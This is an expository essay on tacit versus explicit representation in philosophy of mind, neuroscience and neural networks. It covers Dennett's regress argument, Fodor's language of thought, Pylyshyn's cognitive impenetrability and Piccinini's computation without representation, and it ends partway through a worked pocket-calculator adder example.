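# Tacit representation in brains and neural networks, and whether descriptions of stimuli capture it

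## What explicit, implicit and tacit representation mean

Tacit representation is a term from the philosophy of mind for know-how that is built into the way a system works, without a separate part of the system that stands for what it knows. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described it alongside explicit and implicit representation in his 1982 essay "Styles of Mental Representation". The idea matters in philosophy, neuroscience and the study of artificial neural networks because researchers in all three fields explain what a system does by saying what its internal states represent. If some knowledge has no internal state of its own, these explanations may leave it out.

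Riding a bicycle is a common illustration. A practised rider can stay upright but can usually say little about how. The rider's brain may store a rule, such as "steer towards the side you are falling to", and use it too quickly for the rider to notice. Or the brain may contain no such rule, and its connections may have the right strengths for a lean to the left to produce a turn to the left.

### Vehicles, activations and weights

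A representation's vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, and its content is what it represents. Winning and Bechtel (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Philosophy of Mind*, trace the word "vehicle" to a work that Dennett published in 1969, and give black ink on a page and patterns of electricity in a wire as examples. A vehicle and its content can have different properties. When the word "red" is printed in black ink, the vehicle is black but the content concerns red. Confusing the two causes problems in research on artificial networks, where "feature" sometimes means a pattern inside the network and sometimes means the property of the input that the pattern represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) discusses this ambiguity in terms of vehicle and content.

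If the rider's brain stores the steering rule, then, there must be a vehicle for it somewhere. An artificial network makes it easier to see what the alternative would be. Such a network consists of simple units with connections between them. Each unit has an activation, its momentary level of activity, and each connection has a weight, its lasting strength. A unit that receives activations a₁, a₂ and so on, through connections with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, takes on the activation

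a = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

where b is a constant and f is some fixed function. Activations change with every input. Weights change while the network learns, and then usually stay put. In a brain, the nearest counterpart of an activation is how fast a neuron fires, and the counterpart of a weight is the strength of a synapse, the junction through which one neuron affects another.

A network therefore stores what it has learned in its weights, even while it is idle. In *Mental Explicitness*, Steiner (2005) calls this storage superpositional because the same weights hold many pieces of knowledge at once. As a result, nobody can identify a particular set of weights that holds one piece and no other. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that neural networks lack explicit knowledge of rules because their weights don't match rules one to one.

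### Dennett's three styles

Dennett's definition of explicit representation, quoted by Chandler (2000) in *On Being Inexplicit*, requires a physically structured object in the functionally relevant place. The object must belong to a system of elements that have an interpretation, and the larger system must have a mechanism for reading it. In an example from Spitzer (2016), *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, the word "cat" explicitly represents a cat. It would not do so for a machine that stored the word but could not read it. Chandler adds that writers on the subject generally want to exclude connection weights from the definition, because whatever information they hold does not seem available to the system for further reasoning.

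A system implicitly represents whatever follows logically from what it explicitly represents. In Spitzer's example, a system explicitly represents that Eeyore is a donkey and that all donkeys have ears. It then implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if it has never considered whether he does. Chandler is not sure that implicit representation explains any behaviour until the system draws the conclusion, which makes it explicit.

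A system represents a rule tacitly when it follows the rule without containing a vehicle for it or premises from which it follows. For example, a single unit with two inputs, a weight of 1 on each, b equal to 0, and an f that leaves the sum unchanged has activation a₁ + a₂. It produces 5 from 2 and 3, and adds any other pair of numbers equally well. The unit contains no statement that 2 + 3 = 5 and no axioms of arithmetic from which anyone could derive this. A program that looked up its answers in a stored table of the hundred sums of two digits would also produce 5, but its table entries would be explicit representations. Spitzer makes the same contrast for a pocket calculator, which was Dennett's own example.

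This is more an illustration than a definition. Chandler quotes Dennett's concession that "tacit" still had only "an impressionistic, ostensive definition", meaning one that works by pointing at cases. Such a definition may include too much. Planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws, but hardly anyone would say that they know the laws, even tacitly. For this reason, *What Do Large Language Models Know?* takes up the philosopher Martin Davies's proposal that tacit knowledge should be weaker than explicit knowledge of a rule but stronger than mere conformity to it.

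Psychologists use "implicit" more broadly than Dennett did. Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, apply it to supporting facts that a representation conveys without spelling them out. Someone who calls a man a bachelor conveys explicitly that he is a bachelor and implicitly that he is unmarried. They also count as implicit some things that follow from how a system uses a representation, so their usage extends well beyond logical consequence.

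### What "explicit" can mean

The meaning of "explicit" varies more. In everyday speech, knowledge is explicit if the person who has it can put it into words. For Dennett, it is explicit if a distinct internal state stands for it and the system uses that state as standing for it. Similarly, for Dienes and Perner, it is explicit if some internal state has the function of indicating the fact in question. Neuroscientists often call information explicit when it is linearly decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the recorded activity is enough to recover it. If n neurons fire at rates r₁ to rₙ, the researcher looks for fixed weights w₁ to wₙ such that w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ is above some threshold when the animal is looking at a cat and below it otherwise. These weights are part of the researcher's decoder and need not match any synapse in the animal.

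An experiment on unnoticed words illustrates how a representation can be explicit in Dennett's sense but not in the everyday sense. An experimenter flashes the word "butter" too briefly for people to notice, then asks them to name a milk product. They answer "butter" more often than they would have without the flash, but if asked which word appeared, they do not name it. Dienes and Perner suggest that the flash produces an internal state for "butter", but that nothing in the person represents the fact that a word appeared. On that reading, the brain has an explicit representation that the person cannot report as something seen. Steiner thinks much of the confusion in this area comes from ignoring such cases, and distinguishes what a system explicitly represents from what a person explicitly knows.

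Linear decodability differs from both the presence of information and its use. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Its output contains the information the brain will use to identify an object. But the image of a cat changes with pose, distance and lighting, so later stages of the visual system have to process the signals further before a weighted sum can pick out the cat. The retina therefore carries the object's identity, but not explicitly in the neuroscientists' sense. Conversely, a rat's brain activity in a maze might carry the texture of the walls in a linearly decodable form without that information affecting anything the rat does. A neuroscientist could call this information explicit, but Dennett could not, because no mechanism in the rat reads it.

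Other proposals draw these distinctions differently. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh, whose view Chandler summarises, objected to definitions based only on structure. For Kirsh, information is explicit only if the system can access it in constant time, meaning a time that does not grow with the complexity of what it has to read. A long logical formula in a computer's memory may count as explicit under Dennett's definition but fail Kirsh's test, because working out what it means takes too long. Chandler does not think this matters much, arguing that the information is explicit once the system has extracted and used it.

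### Information, usability and use

The disagreement over "explicit" reflects a wider one about what counts as a representation. Baker and colleagues, who include philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sort the existing views into three levels. They do not rank the levels, and they think each suits different research. They also think much apparent disagreement comes from people working at different levels without saying so.

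At Level 1, representations are information, so an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, provided the dependence is not spurious. A person's heart rate represents their excitement, and any layer of a neural network represents the network's input. This notion is convenient because a researcher can establish it with a correlation, but it does not allow for misrepresentation. Someone who puts on glasses with prisms that flip the image will at first reach to the wrong side of things. We would naturally say that their visual system is misrepresenting where those things are, but its states carry just as much information about the scene as before, so Level 1 does not count this as misrepresentation.

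Level 2 adds that the information must be usable, meaning that it is relevant to something the system is trying to do, is in a format the rest of the system could use, or both. Linear decoding is the standard test. Researchers say that neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway in primates, represent kinds of object, partly because a linear decoder can read the kind of object from their activity. Level 2 also helps explain why the brain processes visual signals at all. Processing cannot add information about the scene to what the eye has sent, but it can make that information easier to use. Level 2 also allows for mistakes. Suppose a brain region responds both to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. At Level 1, it represents "face or outlet". At Level 2, if we assume that its task is to help find other people, it misrepresents the outlet as a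 face.

At Level 3 the system has to use the state. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which a subject watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many parts of the nervous system carry information about the motion of particular dots, but perhaps only some of them contribute to the judgement. The motion-sensitive area MT qualifies because intervening on it changes the decisions monkeys make in tasks like this. Decoding alone could not have shown that. Even a causal result can leave open what the state represents. Physiologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and triggers the frog's strike at prey, and philosophers still argue over whether the region represents "frog food" or "small moving object".

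For artificial networks, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts a strict standard of this last type. On this standard, a pattern of activations represents a property if it correlates with the property, the model uses that information in its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

Working neuroscientists often use the term "representation" less strictly. The philosophers Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed researchers in neuroscience, psychology and philosophy, and received about 800 responses. In the discussion *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), they explained that neuroscientists were very reluctant to say that brain activity misrepresents anything. They concluded that neuroscientists do not separate representations from natural signs. Smoke, for example, is a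 natural sign of fire, and it cannot misrepresent the fire the way an inaccurate map misrepresents a city.

Tacit knowledge fits awkwardly into all three levels. They apply to internal states that a researcher might measure, such as activity in a brain scan or the activations of units, and for the most part to states that vary with what is going on. The weights of the adding unit are 1 and 1 whatever numbers come in. They carry no information about the present input, so they fail even the loosest test for representing it, and yet they are the reason the sums come out right. (The weights of a trained network may well carry information about the examples it learned from, but that is a different thing to represent.)

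### Stimulus descriptions and the question they raise

In practice, both neuroscientists and people who study artificial networks tend to describe an internal state by the stimuli it responds to or stands for. The classic example is a neuron "for" edges. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, respond when a brighter patch lies next to a darker one at a particular angle. In Middlebrooks's discussion, the neuroscientist John Krakauer traced the habit of calling such informational content "representation" back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, the physiologists who made these cells famous. But Baker and colleagues point out that the same response correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture, so correlation alone can't establish which of these the cell represents.

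The counterpart in an artificial network is a unit "for" dogs. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* opens with a passage in which Elhage and colleagues describe how convenient it would be if each unit in an ideal image classifier responded to a single visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Researchers now mostly look for features in patterns across many units, using tools such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. They still usually describe each feature by naming a property of the input.

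Joseph Emerson connected this habit with Dennett's idea in a 2024 review of research comparing representations in brains and artificial networks. Emerson assumed that we can understand the representations in both entirely in terms of sensory stimuli, but noted near the end that tacit representation might undermine this assumption. Emerson found very little written about this for either brains or networks.

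That remark combines two questions. The first is whether brains and networks have tacit knowledge at all, as opposed to explicit rules that nobody has located yet. The second is what a stimulus description would miss if they do, and answering yes to the first does not settle it. Someone who tabulated the adding unit's activation for every pair of digits could predict its response to any of those pairs without mentioning a weight. The table would not show why the unit adds, or what it would do if one of its two connections were weaker.

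## The view that computation requires representation

Opponents of tacit representation hold that the bicycle rider's brain contains the rule for steering, in a form that some part of the brain can read but the rider cannot report. They argue mainly from the premise that computing means operating on representations, so if the brain produces skilled behaviour by computing, it must contain representations. Dennett questioned this premise. Its defenders took it largely from the digital computer, whose designers know which of its states stand for what.

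### Thinking as the manipulation of symbols

The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made the premise precise in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), which defined a "physical symbol system". Its symbols are physical patterns, such as marks on a tape, that combine into expressions. The system has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if having the expression allows the system to affect the object, or to behave in ways that depend on it. Some expressions designate the system's own processes, and the system interprets such an expression by carrying out the process, which is roughly how a computer runs a program.

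One of Newell and Simon's further requirements is that an expression must exist for every process the machine can carry out. This nearly rules out abilities that the system cannot refer to. But an expression can designate a process without describing how it works. For example, the instruction "ADD" in a computer program designates what the adding circuit does, but nobody could reconstruct the circuit's wiring from it.

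Their hypothesis is that physical symbol systems are both necessary and sufficient for the kind of intelligence humans have. "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough symbol system to be intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. They compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease and said that it could be false. Only the necessity claim bears on tacit knowledge. An intelligent neural network would not immediately refute it, because the hypothesis predicts that a close enough look at the network would reveal symbols.

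The philosopher Jerry Fodor turned the idea into a theory of thought in *The Language of Thought* (1975). In this theory, thoughts are sentences in an inner language distinct from any spoken language, and thinking consists of operations that depend on the form of those sentences. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, compare the inner language to a computer's machine language, and note that many defenders now think there may be several such languages, which differ between species or between systems within one mind.

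Spitzer illustrates the theory with the inference from "Socrates is short and ugly" to "Socrates is short". Let S be the inner symbol for Socrates being short, and U the symbol for Socrates being ugly. The first thought is then the expression S & U. The system has an operation that responds to any expression of the form P & Q by producing P. It detects the "&", finds S to the left of it and produces a new copy of S. The system now has the thought that Socrates is short.

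The operation depended only on the shapes and arrangement of the symbols, not on any facts about Socrates. Shape and arrangement are physical properties, so they can be causes. Yet S is true whenever S & U is true, so the operation never leads from a truth to a falsehood. This appealed to people who wanted to explain how a physical brain could reason.

Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn later compared such a machine with a simple neural network in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). One node in the network is labeled "A & B", another is labeled "A", and activity in the first causes activity in the second. The network seems to make the same inference, but the labels are only there for the human reader, and the network would run the same way with different ones. In the symbol machine, the expression A & B physically contains the expression A, and changing the symbols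 changes what the machine does.

The symbol machine must have A & B on its tape, but the rule need not be there. The machine may be built to write P whenever something of the form P & Q appears. Fodor and Pylyshyn state that their view does not require explicit rules. So even in the standard example of symbolic reasoning, the rule can be tacit in Dennett's sense, although the data must be explicitly represented.

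### Fodor's argument from choice

Fodor's main argument in 1975 for representations in the brain was that the only remotely plausible models of cognition treat it as computation, and computation needs a medium, meaning a system of representations. Because a remotely plausible theory is better than none, he concluded that we are provisionally committed to saying that organisms have such a system.

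The second premise does most of the work, and Fodor supports it with a model of how agents choose:

1. The agent is in some situation S.
2. The agent believes that certain actions B₁ to Bₙ are possible in S.
3. For each action, the agent works out what would probably follow: "if I do Bᵢ in S, then, with a certain probability, Cᵢ".
4. The agent ranks these consequences by preference.
5. The choice depends on the preferences and the probabilities together.

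A hiker can wade across a stream or walk to a bridge. The hiker thinks wading has a 70% chance of a quick, dry crossing and a 30% chance of a soaking. Suppose a dry crossing is worth 10 to the hiker, a soaking −20 and the walk to the bridge 3. If the hiker weights each value by its probability, wading is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, which is less than 3, so the hiker walks to the bridge.

The soaking is part of the reason for the choice, but it never happens, so it cannot be a cause of the choice. A state of the hiker that stands for the soaking can cause the choice. The hiker also needs states that stand for the other outcomes and for the actions themselves, since the hiker has to consider wading without doing it. Fodor summarises the argument as "No representations, no computations. No computations, no model." He directed it against the behaviourists, psychologists who wanted to explain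 actions as trained responses to the environment. Fodor argued that because they could appeal only to stimuli that had actually occurred, they had to deny the obvious fact that people sometimes act after considering what might happen.

Fodor's argument is hard to reject in cases like the hiker's. But he claims only that some agents deliberate this way some of the time, and admits that people often don't, so the argument falls well short of showing that all computation requires representation. The rider who turns the handlebars to the left, for example, need not be comparing possible falls. Fodor also argues that learning and perception involve computing over representations, but each of those claims needs its own defence.

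A more general reason for tying computation to representation is that otherwise it is hard to say what isn't computing. If agreement with a formula were enough, the planets would be computing their orbits. In the exchange *What Is Computational Psychology?* (1984), Margaret Boden defines computation as drawing inferences from representations, and the philosopher Hugh Mellor accepts the definition and applies it to a spherical bubble. We can work out the bubble's surface area A from its volume V, using A = (36πV²)^(1/3). The bubble's area always agrees with this formula, but the bubble isn't computing it, because on Boden's definition it would have to draw an inference from one representation to another, and it draws none. Mellor concludes that neither its volume nor its area represents anything.

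### Tying shoes from instructions

Fodor (1968) had already tried to extend the view to skills that people cannot describe. *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* gives a deliberately silly account of how we tie our shoes. A little man lives in the head and keeps a library. When you decide to tie your shoes, he fetches a volume called *Tying One's Shoes*, reads the instruction to take the left free end of the lace in the left hand, and pushes a button labelled with those words. Wheels, levers and hydraulics then move the hand. He follows the remaining instructions in the same way until he reaches the word "end", then returns the book to its shelf.

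The usual complaint is that this explains nothing, because the little man already has the intelligence that needs explaining. Fodor replies that the little man only stands in for mechanisms that psychologists cannot yet describe. The instructions are what do the explaining. A theorist can also divide the work up. Fodor imagines the little man ringing a shop foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, whose workers do smaller jobs such as flexing the fingers of the left hand. (Whether this avoids an endless regress of readers and manuals is a question for Dennett's own case.)

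Fodor calls this knowledge "tacit" because people who have it can't state it. By Dennett's definitions it is explicit, because the brain stores the instructions and has something that reads them. The two philosophers therefore use the same word for nearly opposite things, and Fodor is defending hidden explicit knowledge. His view resembles the claim that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts.

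The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* sets out Fodor's argument that we can have evidence for the instructions even if nobody can report them. Suppose engineers build a machine that optimally simulates a person's shoe-tying by running through a list of instructions. We know what causes the machine's behaviour, and like effects have like causes, so we may infer that the person is running through the same instructions.

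But different causes can have similar effects. The same article describes an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine in which half of a group of Danish boys learn English from an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin and half from a streamlined modern one. The two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so the boys all end up sounding alike, although each grammar guides only half of them. The adding unit and the program with a table of sums are a sharper example, since they give the same sum for every pair of digits but only the program looks anything up. Fodor could ask for a closer match, for instance in errors and reaction times. That would rule out some explanations, but mechanisms that use no list of instructions would still be possible.

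### Pylyshyn's test

A system can't need a further instruction for every instruction it follows. A computer can follow an instruction to add two numbers because its circuits add without further instructions. Pylyshyn (1980), in *Computation and cognition*, calls such fixed capacities the functional architecture, and distinguishes them from the representations and procedures that a mind uses on particular occasions. De Sousa (1991), in *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, describes the architecture as the components that work as they do merely because of the laws of nature, without anyone having programmed them.

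Pylyshyn proposed a test for which side of this line a process falls on. A process is "cognitively impenetrable" if goals, beliefs, inferences and tacit knowledge (in Fodor's sense) cannot influence it. Beliefs do influence how people respond to a fire alarm. They may run for the exit, but if they believe it is a drill they may finish their coffee first. The sound is the same in both cases, so the explanation has to mention what they take it to mean. Bright light, on the other hand, makes people's pupils shrink whatever they believe about the light, and a physiologist can explain that without mentioning representations.

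Pylyshyn used the test to argue against colleagues as well as to defend the general view. In experiments by the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn, people took longer to shift their attention between two places on an imagined map if the places were further apart. Kosslyn took this as evidence of an inner medium with something like spatial distances. Such a medium would be part of the architecture. Pylyshyn suspected that people knew how long it takes to look across a real map and were reproducing those times. When Pylyshyn asked people to imagine a light going off at one place and on at another, distance no longer affected the time they took. If instructions can remove the effect, it probably does not come from a fixed medium.

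The test is more informative when a process turns out to be penetrable. If changing someone's beliefs changes a process in a way that makes sense given those beliefs, that is good evidence that the process uses representations. But a process that beliefs don't affect may still use representations of its own. Visual illusions usually persist after people learn that they are illusions, and most vision scientists would still say that the visual system represents edges and depths. So showing that beliefs don't affect a skill doesn't establish that the skill belongs to the architecture.

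Still, Pylyshyn's division partly supports Dennett's view. A symbol system needs an architecture that carries out its operations, and nothing in the system has to represent how that architecture works. The remaining dispute is about how much of what we call knowledge belongs in the architecture. Someone who follows Fodor would say that very little does, and that the system represents nearly all of it.

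### Systematic thought

The best-known argument that the mind contains structured symbols starts with an observation about language. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that we never meet native speakers of English who can say that John loves the girl but don't know how to say that the girl loves John. They call this systematicity. We should expect it if sentences have parts, because anyone who knows the words, and knows that a noun phrase can come before or after "loves", can produce both sentences. It would be puzzling if people learned English by memorising a phrase book, because they could learn one page and not the next.

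Fodor and Pylyshyn then apply the same reasoning to thought. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They argue that this is because the two thoughts consist of the same symbols in different arrangements. If a network had one unit for "John as lover" and another, unrelated unit for "John as beloved", it could have either unit without the other. Its structure therefore wouldn't explain why people who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other.

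An older argument, from productivity, relied on the claim that people could in principle think infinitely many thoughts. Critics could reply that nobody ever does. The argument from systematicity needs only a few ordinary thoughts. It also extends to animals, if Fodor and Pylyshyn are right that any animal that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square. They were "prepared to bet" on this but did not have the data. Porot and Mandelbaum note that researchers can't ask animals or infants what they are thinking, so tests have to rely on what the animals or infants can learn.

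McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux*, describes the result as a dilemma for anyone who thinks the mind is a neural network. If the network cannot explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind. If it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, it isn't an alternative to one. De Sousa thinks this leaves out a possibility. Something can be systematic without having symbols that combine like words, and de Sousa points out that the causal laws of nature are highly systematic without being digital. This seems right, but it leaves open what other kind of mechanism would link the thought about John to the thought about the girl, and Fodor and Pylyshyn can fairly ask for one.

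More recent defenders rely less on such arguments. Porot and Mandelbaum describe a newer strategy of looking for particular features of language in thought, such as logical operators, and comparing the results with rival theories' predictions. Infants are a test case. Some researchers think babies may have a concept equivalent to "not" by 12 months or earlier, while others put it at 17 to 19 months. Many defenders also accept that the mind uses maps and images alongside sentences, and they treat the language of thought as a working hypothesis, whereas Fodor claimed to have the only theory available.

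### What an ant has to remember

The psychologist Randy Gallistel and the cognitive scientist Adam Philip King make a different case in their book *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009). Many computations combine values that become available at different times, so an earlier value has to be stored until it is needed, in a form that the later computation can read. Gallistel and King consider such a value a symbol, and they argue that any brain that carries out such computations must have a memory that can write symbols and read them back.

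Their favourite example is the desert ant. A foraging ant wanders away from its nest along a twisting path, and once it finds food it runs home in a nearly straight line, without following a scent or looking at the nest. If an experimenter moves it from the food to somewhere else, it runs in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from the food, and then starts searching.

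The ant manages this by path integration, which means keeping a running total of its movements. Each time it moves a distance d in the direction θ, its position changes from (x, y) to

(x + d cos θ, y + d sin θ)

with the nest at (0, 0). Suppose the ant has gone a total of 30 metres east and 40 metres north. The way home is then 30 metres west and 40 metres south, a straight run of √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres. To find this out, the ant needs the total from its earlier movements when it makes the next one. Ants can also return to a place where they previously found food, so they have to keep some positions between trips.

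Gallistel and King think this is a serious problem for the common view that memory consists of changes in the strength of synapses. The ant could end up at any of an enormous number of positions, so evolution can't have provided a separate response for each. A changed synapse alters how signals flow through the brain, but it is not obvious how a later computation could read from it that the food was 30 metres east. According to Porot and Mandelbaum, Gallistel and King also cite scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it, as evidence that animals without language can build up thoughts without limit. Porot and Mandelbaum call this kind of evidence controversial.

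The ant's behavior is good evidence that something in its brain stands for its position. It is less clear that this has to be a symbol in a separate memory. A group of neurons could keep the running total in its own pattern of activity, and each new movement could shift the pattern, without storing a number and fetching it again. It is harder to explain in this way how the ant remembers positions from one trip to the next. But even if Gallistel and King are right about all of this, their argument requires the ant to represent only the total, not the rule for adding to it. The formula with the sines and cosines could be built entirely into the ant's wiring.

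### Computation without representation

In the 2008 paper "Computation without Representation", the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argues against this view, holding that we can say what computation is without mentioning what anything stands for. A mathematician defines a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by listing which mark it writes for each mark it reads. This definition doesn't require the marks to have a meaning. A machine that turns the string "abb" into "bba" is computing, even if the letters don't stand for anything.

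Piccinini defines a computer as a mechanism whose function is to manipulate states according to a rule that depends only on differences between those states. By this definition, whether or not Mellor's bubble represents anything, it doesn't compute, because it has no such function.

Fodor is closer to this position than the slogan about computation and representation suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, he agreed that the steps of a computation are not sensitive to meaning. The Socrates machine would get from S & U to S whatever S meant. But he held that meaning helps determine which computational state a system is in. De Sousa assumes that all computation involves representation on the grounds that shuffling symbols would otherwise be pointless, but a pointless computation would still be a computation.

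The philosopher Oron Shagrir gives the best reply to Piccinini. He argues that the physical facts about a device may not determine what it computes. Consider a component with two inputs, each of which can have a low, medium or high voltage. Its output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and medium in every other case. To describe the component as operating on 0s and 1s, we have to decide whether medium counts as 0 or 1.

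| Inputs | Output | If medium counts as 0 | If medium counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The component computes "and" on the first way of counting, because its output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. It computes "or" on the second. Nothing about the component makes one description better than the other. Shagrir suggests that the task the component performs determines which function it computes, and that we identify this task by what the component's states represent.

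Piccinini can answer that we should look at the rest of the machine. If the parts that receive the output treat medium the same way as low, then the component is an "and" gate in that machine, and we can establish this by tracing causes and functions. I find this answer convincing for most artificial devices. It is less decisive for brains, because nobody has a wiring diagram that shows which differences in voltage matter, and neuroscientists usually work out what a circuit does by first asking what its activity is about. However, Piccinini's claim is about what computation is, not how neuroscientists identify it.

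If Piccinini is right, there is no longer a general reason to expect a representation behind every skill. The hiker's choice still requires representations, because the argument for them depends on outcomes that never occur, not on a definition of computation. Losing the general reason is not enough to support a belief in tacit knowledge, because a device that only turns "abb" into "bba" doesn't know anything, even tacitly.

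## Dennett's case for tacit representation

Dennett believed in tacit knowledge because he thought nothing can read a rule unless it can already do some things without reading one. He made this argument in two essays. The first was a book review, *Critical Notice of J. Fodor, The Language of Thought* (1977), which he reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1981) as "A Cure for the Common Code?". The second was "Styles of Mental Representation" (1982). In the review he called know-how that lies in a system's organisation "implicit", and in the later essay he renamed it "tacit".

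Dennett agreed with Fodor that behaviourism had failed, but objected to one of Fodor's footnotes. In it, Fodor wrote that the behaviour of organisms is distinctive because a representation of the rules they follow is among its causes. A planet follows Kepler's laws, but nothing in it represents them. Dennett took Fodor to mean that organisms represent their rules explicitly, and called this "the radical heart of Fodor's position".

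Dennett tested the claim by comparing a fish with a diving bell. A diving bell reaches its equilibrium depth through smaller and smaller corrections, and presumably computes nothing. A fish also keeps to a suitable depth. If Fodor's footnote is right, the fish either contains a representation of its rule or computes no more than the diving bell does. Dennett pointed out that Fodor could have taken a more moderate position, on which decisions gradually become more like computations as animals become more complex. He also saw no reason why simple animals would need a language-like system to represent their options. Fodor had argued that there is no upper limit to how complex an agent's options can be. But a chicken's basic options are fighting, fleeing, feeding and mating, and a dozen variations on each would make only 48.

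### The regress of rules

The fish example makes Fodor's claim look implausible for some animals. Dennett also argued that no system could follow all its rules by representing them explicitly. He took this argument from Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher who had supervised his doctorate.

Ryle's 1949 book *The Concept of Mind* distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. His opponents thought that acting intelligently means considering instructions and then carrying them out. Ryle replied that people can also consider instructions intelligently or stupidly. A chess player has to pick a maxim that suits the position and apply it sensibly. If this always required considering another maxim first, the player would never move. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Dennett judges that Ryle's distinction has held up, and he lists "skill is not represented"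 among Ryle's themes that have returned in cognitive science.

Ryle in turn drew on "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. It concerns three statements:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but asks why he has to accept Z. Achilles gets him to accept a further statement, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true, and writes it in a notebook at the Tortoise's request. The Tortoise then asks why accepting A, B and C should oblige anyone to accept Z, so Achilles needs a statement D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, and so on forever. Achilles ends up with a notebook nearly full of rules, but the Tortoise still hasn't drawn the conclusion,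 because writing down a rule of inference is different from inferring in accordance with it.

In "Styles of Mental Representation", Dennett applied this reasoning to the inside of a thinking system. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a system can follow a rule only by consulting an explicit representation of it.
2. To consult a representation, the system has to find the relevant one, read it and do what it requires. There are right and wrong ways to do this, so the system must follow rules for consulting.
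3. By step 1, it can follow those rules only by consulting explicit representations of them.
4. Step 2 applies to this second consultation too, and to every one after it.
5. The system would therefore have to finish infinitely many consultations before it followed any rule, and no finite system can do that.
6. Some systems do follow rules. So step 1 is false, and they follow at least some rules without consulting a representation of them.

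This remaining know-how can't be implicit in Dennett's sense either. A rule that merely follows from stored statements has no effect until the system infers it, and inferring is what the Tortoise never manages to do. The know-how has to lie in how the system works, which is what Dennett means by "tacit". (Whether it deserves to be called knowledge or representation is a separate dispute.)

The regress argument proves that some know-how is not explicit, but not how much. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation given suitable instructions on its tape. In 1996 the mathematician Yurii Rogozhin described one with only 22 built-in instructions. If the brain were like that, almost everything a person knows could be explicit, and the regress would still end. The brain could also be a machine with no stored rules at all. The argument is consistent with both cases, so it doesn't settle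 whether the bicycle rider's brain contains a rule for steering.

Fodor's story about tying shoes also avoids the regress, because the series of manuals ends with the wheels and levers, which move the hand without reading anything.

The little man himself is a different problem, because he has to understand what he reads. In the review, Dennett set this out as an argument that psychology is impossible. Something is a representation only for someone who uses it, so a system of inner representations needs an inner user. If that user understands things through inner representations, it needs a user of its own. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume had tried to avoid the need for an inner user by proposing that ideas trigger each other through association, but Dennett considered this a well-known failure.

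Dennett thought computers show how to avoid the regress. In a computer, a command to dig goes more or less "straight to the shovel". Switching circuits send the command to the right tool, and nobody in between has to understand it and obey. The circuits do the little man's job without reading further instructions, so Dennett described the data structures of computer science as representations that understand themselves. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith later used the regress against the idea that an artificial network understands a concept by activating a feature for it. Smith asked how the feature would understand the concept.

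### The pocket calculator

Dennett's main example of know-how without a manual is a pocket calculator. One way to build a calculator is to store the answer to every question it might get in a table. To add any two numbers of up to eight digits, the table needs 10⁸ × 10⁸ = 10¹⁶ entries, because each number has 10⁸ possible values. The largest answer, 199,999,998, takes 28 binary digits. At 28 bits per entry, the whole table would fill about 35 million gigabytes.

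An adding circuit does the same job with very few parts. In binary, an eight-digit number takes up to 27 digits, so the circuit can consist of 27 copies of one small unit, one for each column. The unit receives a digit from each number, a and b, and a carry c from the column to its right. It produces a digit of the sum, s, and a carry for the next column, c′:

s = a XOR b XOR c

c′ = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))

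"XOR" gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. "AND" gives 1 if both are, and "OR" gives 1 if at least one is. A unit needs only five gates, since both formulas can share the result of a XOR b, so 135 gates are enough for the whole circuit. To add 2 and 3, which are 10 and 11 in binary, it works like this:

| Column | a | b | Carry in | Sum digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
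| Twos | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
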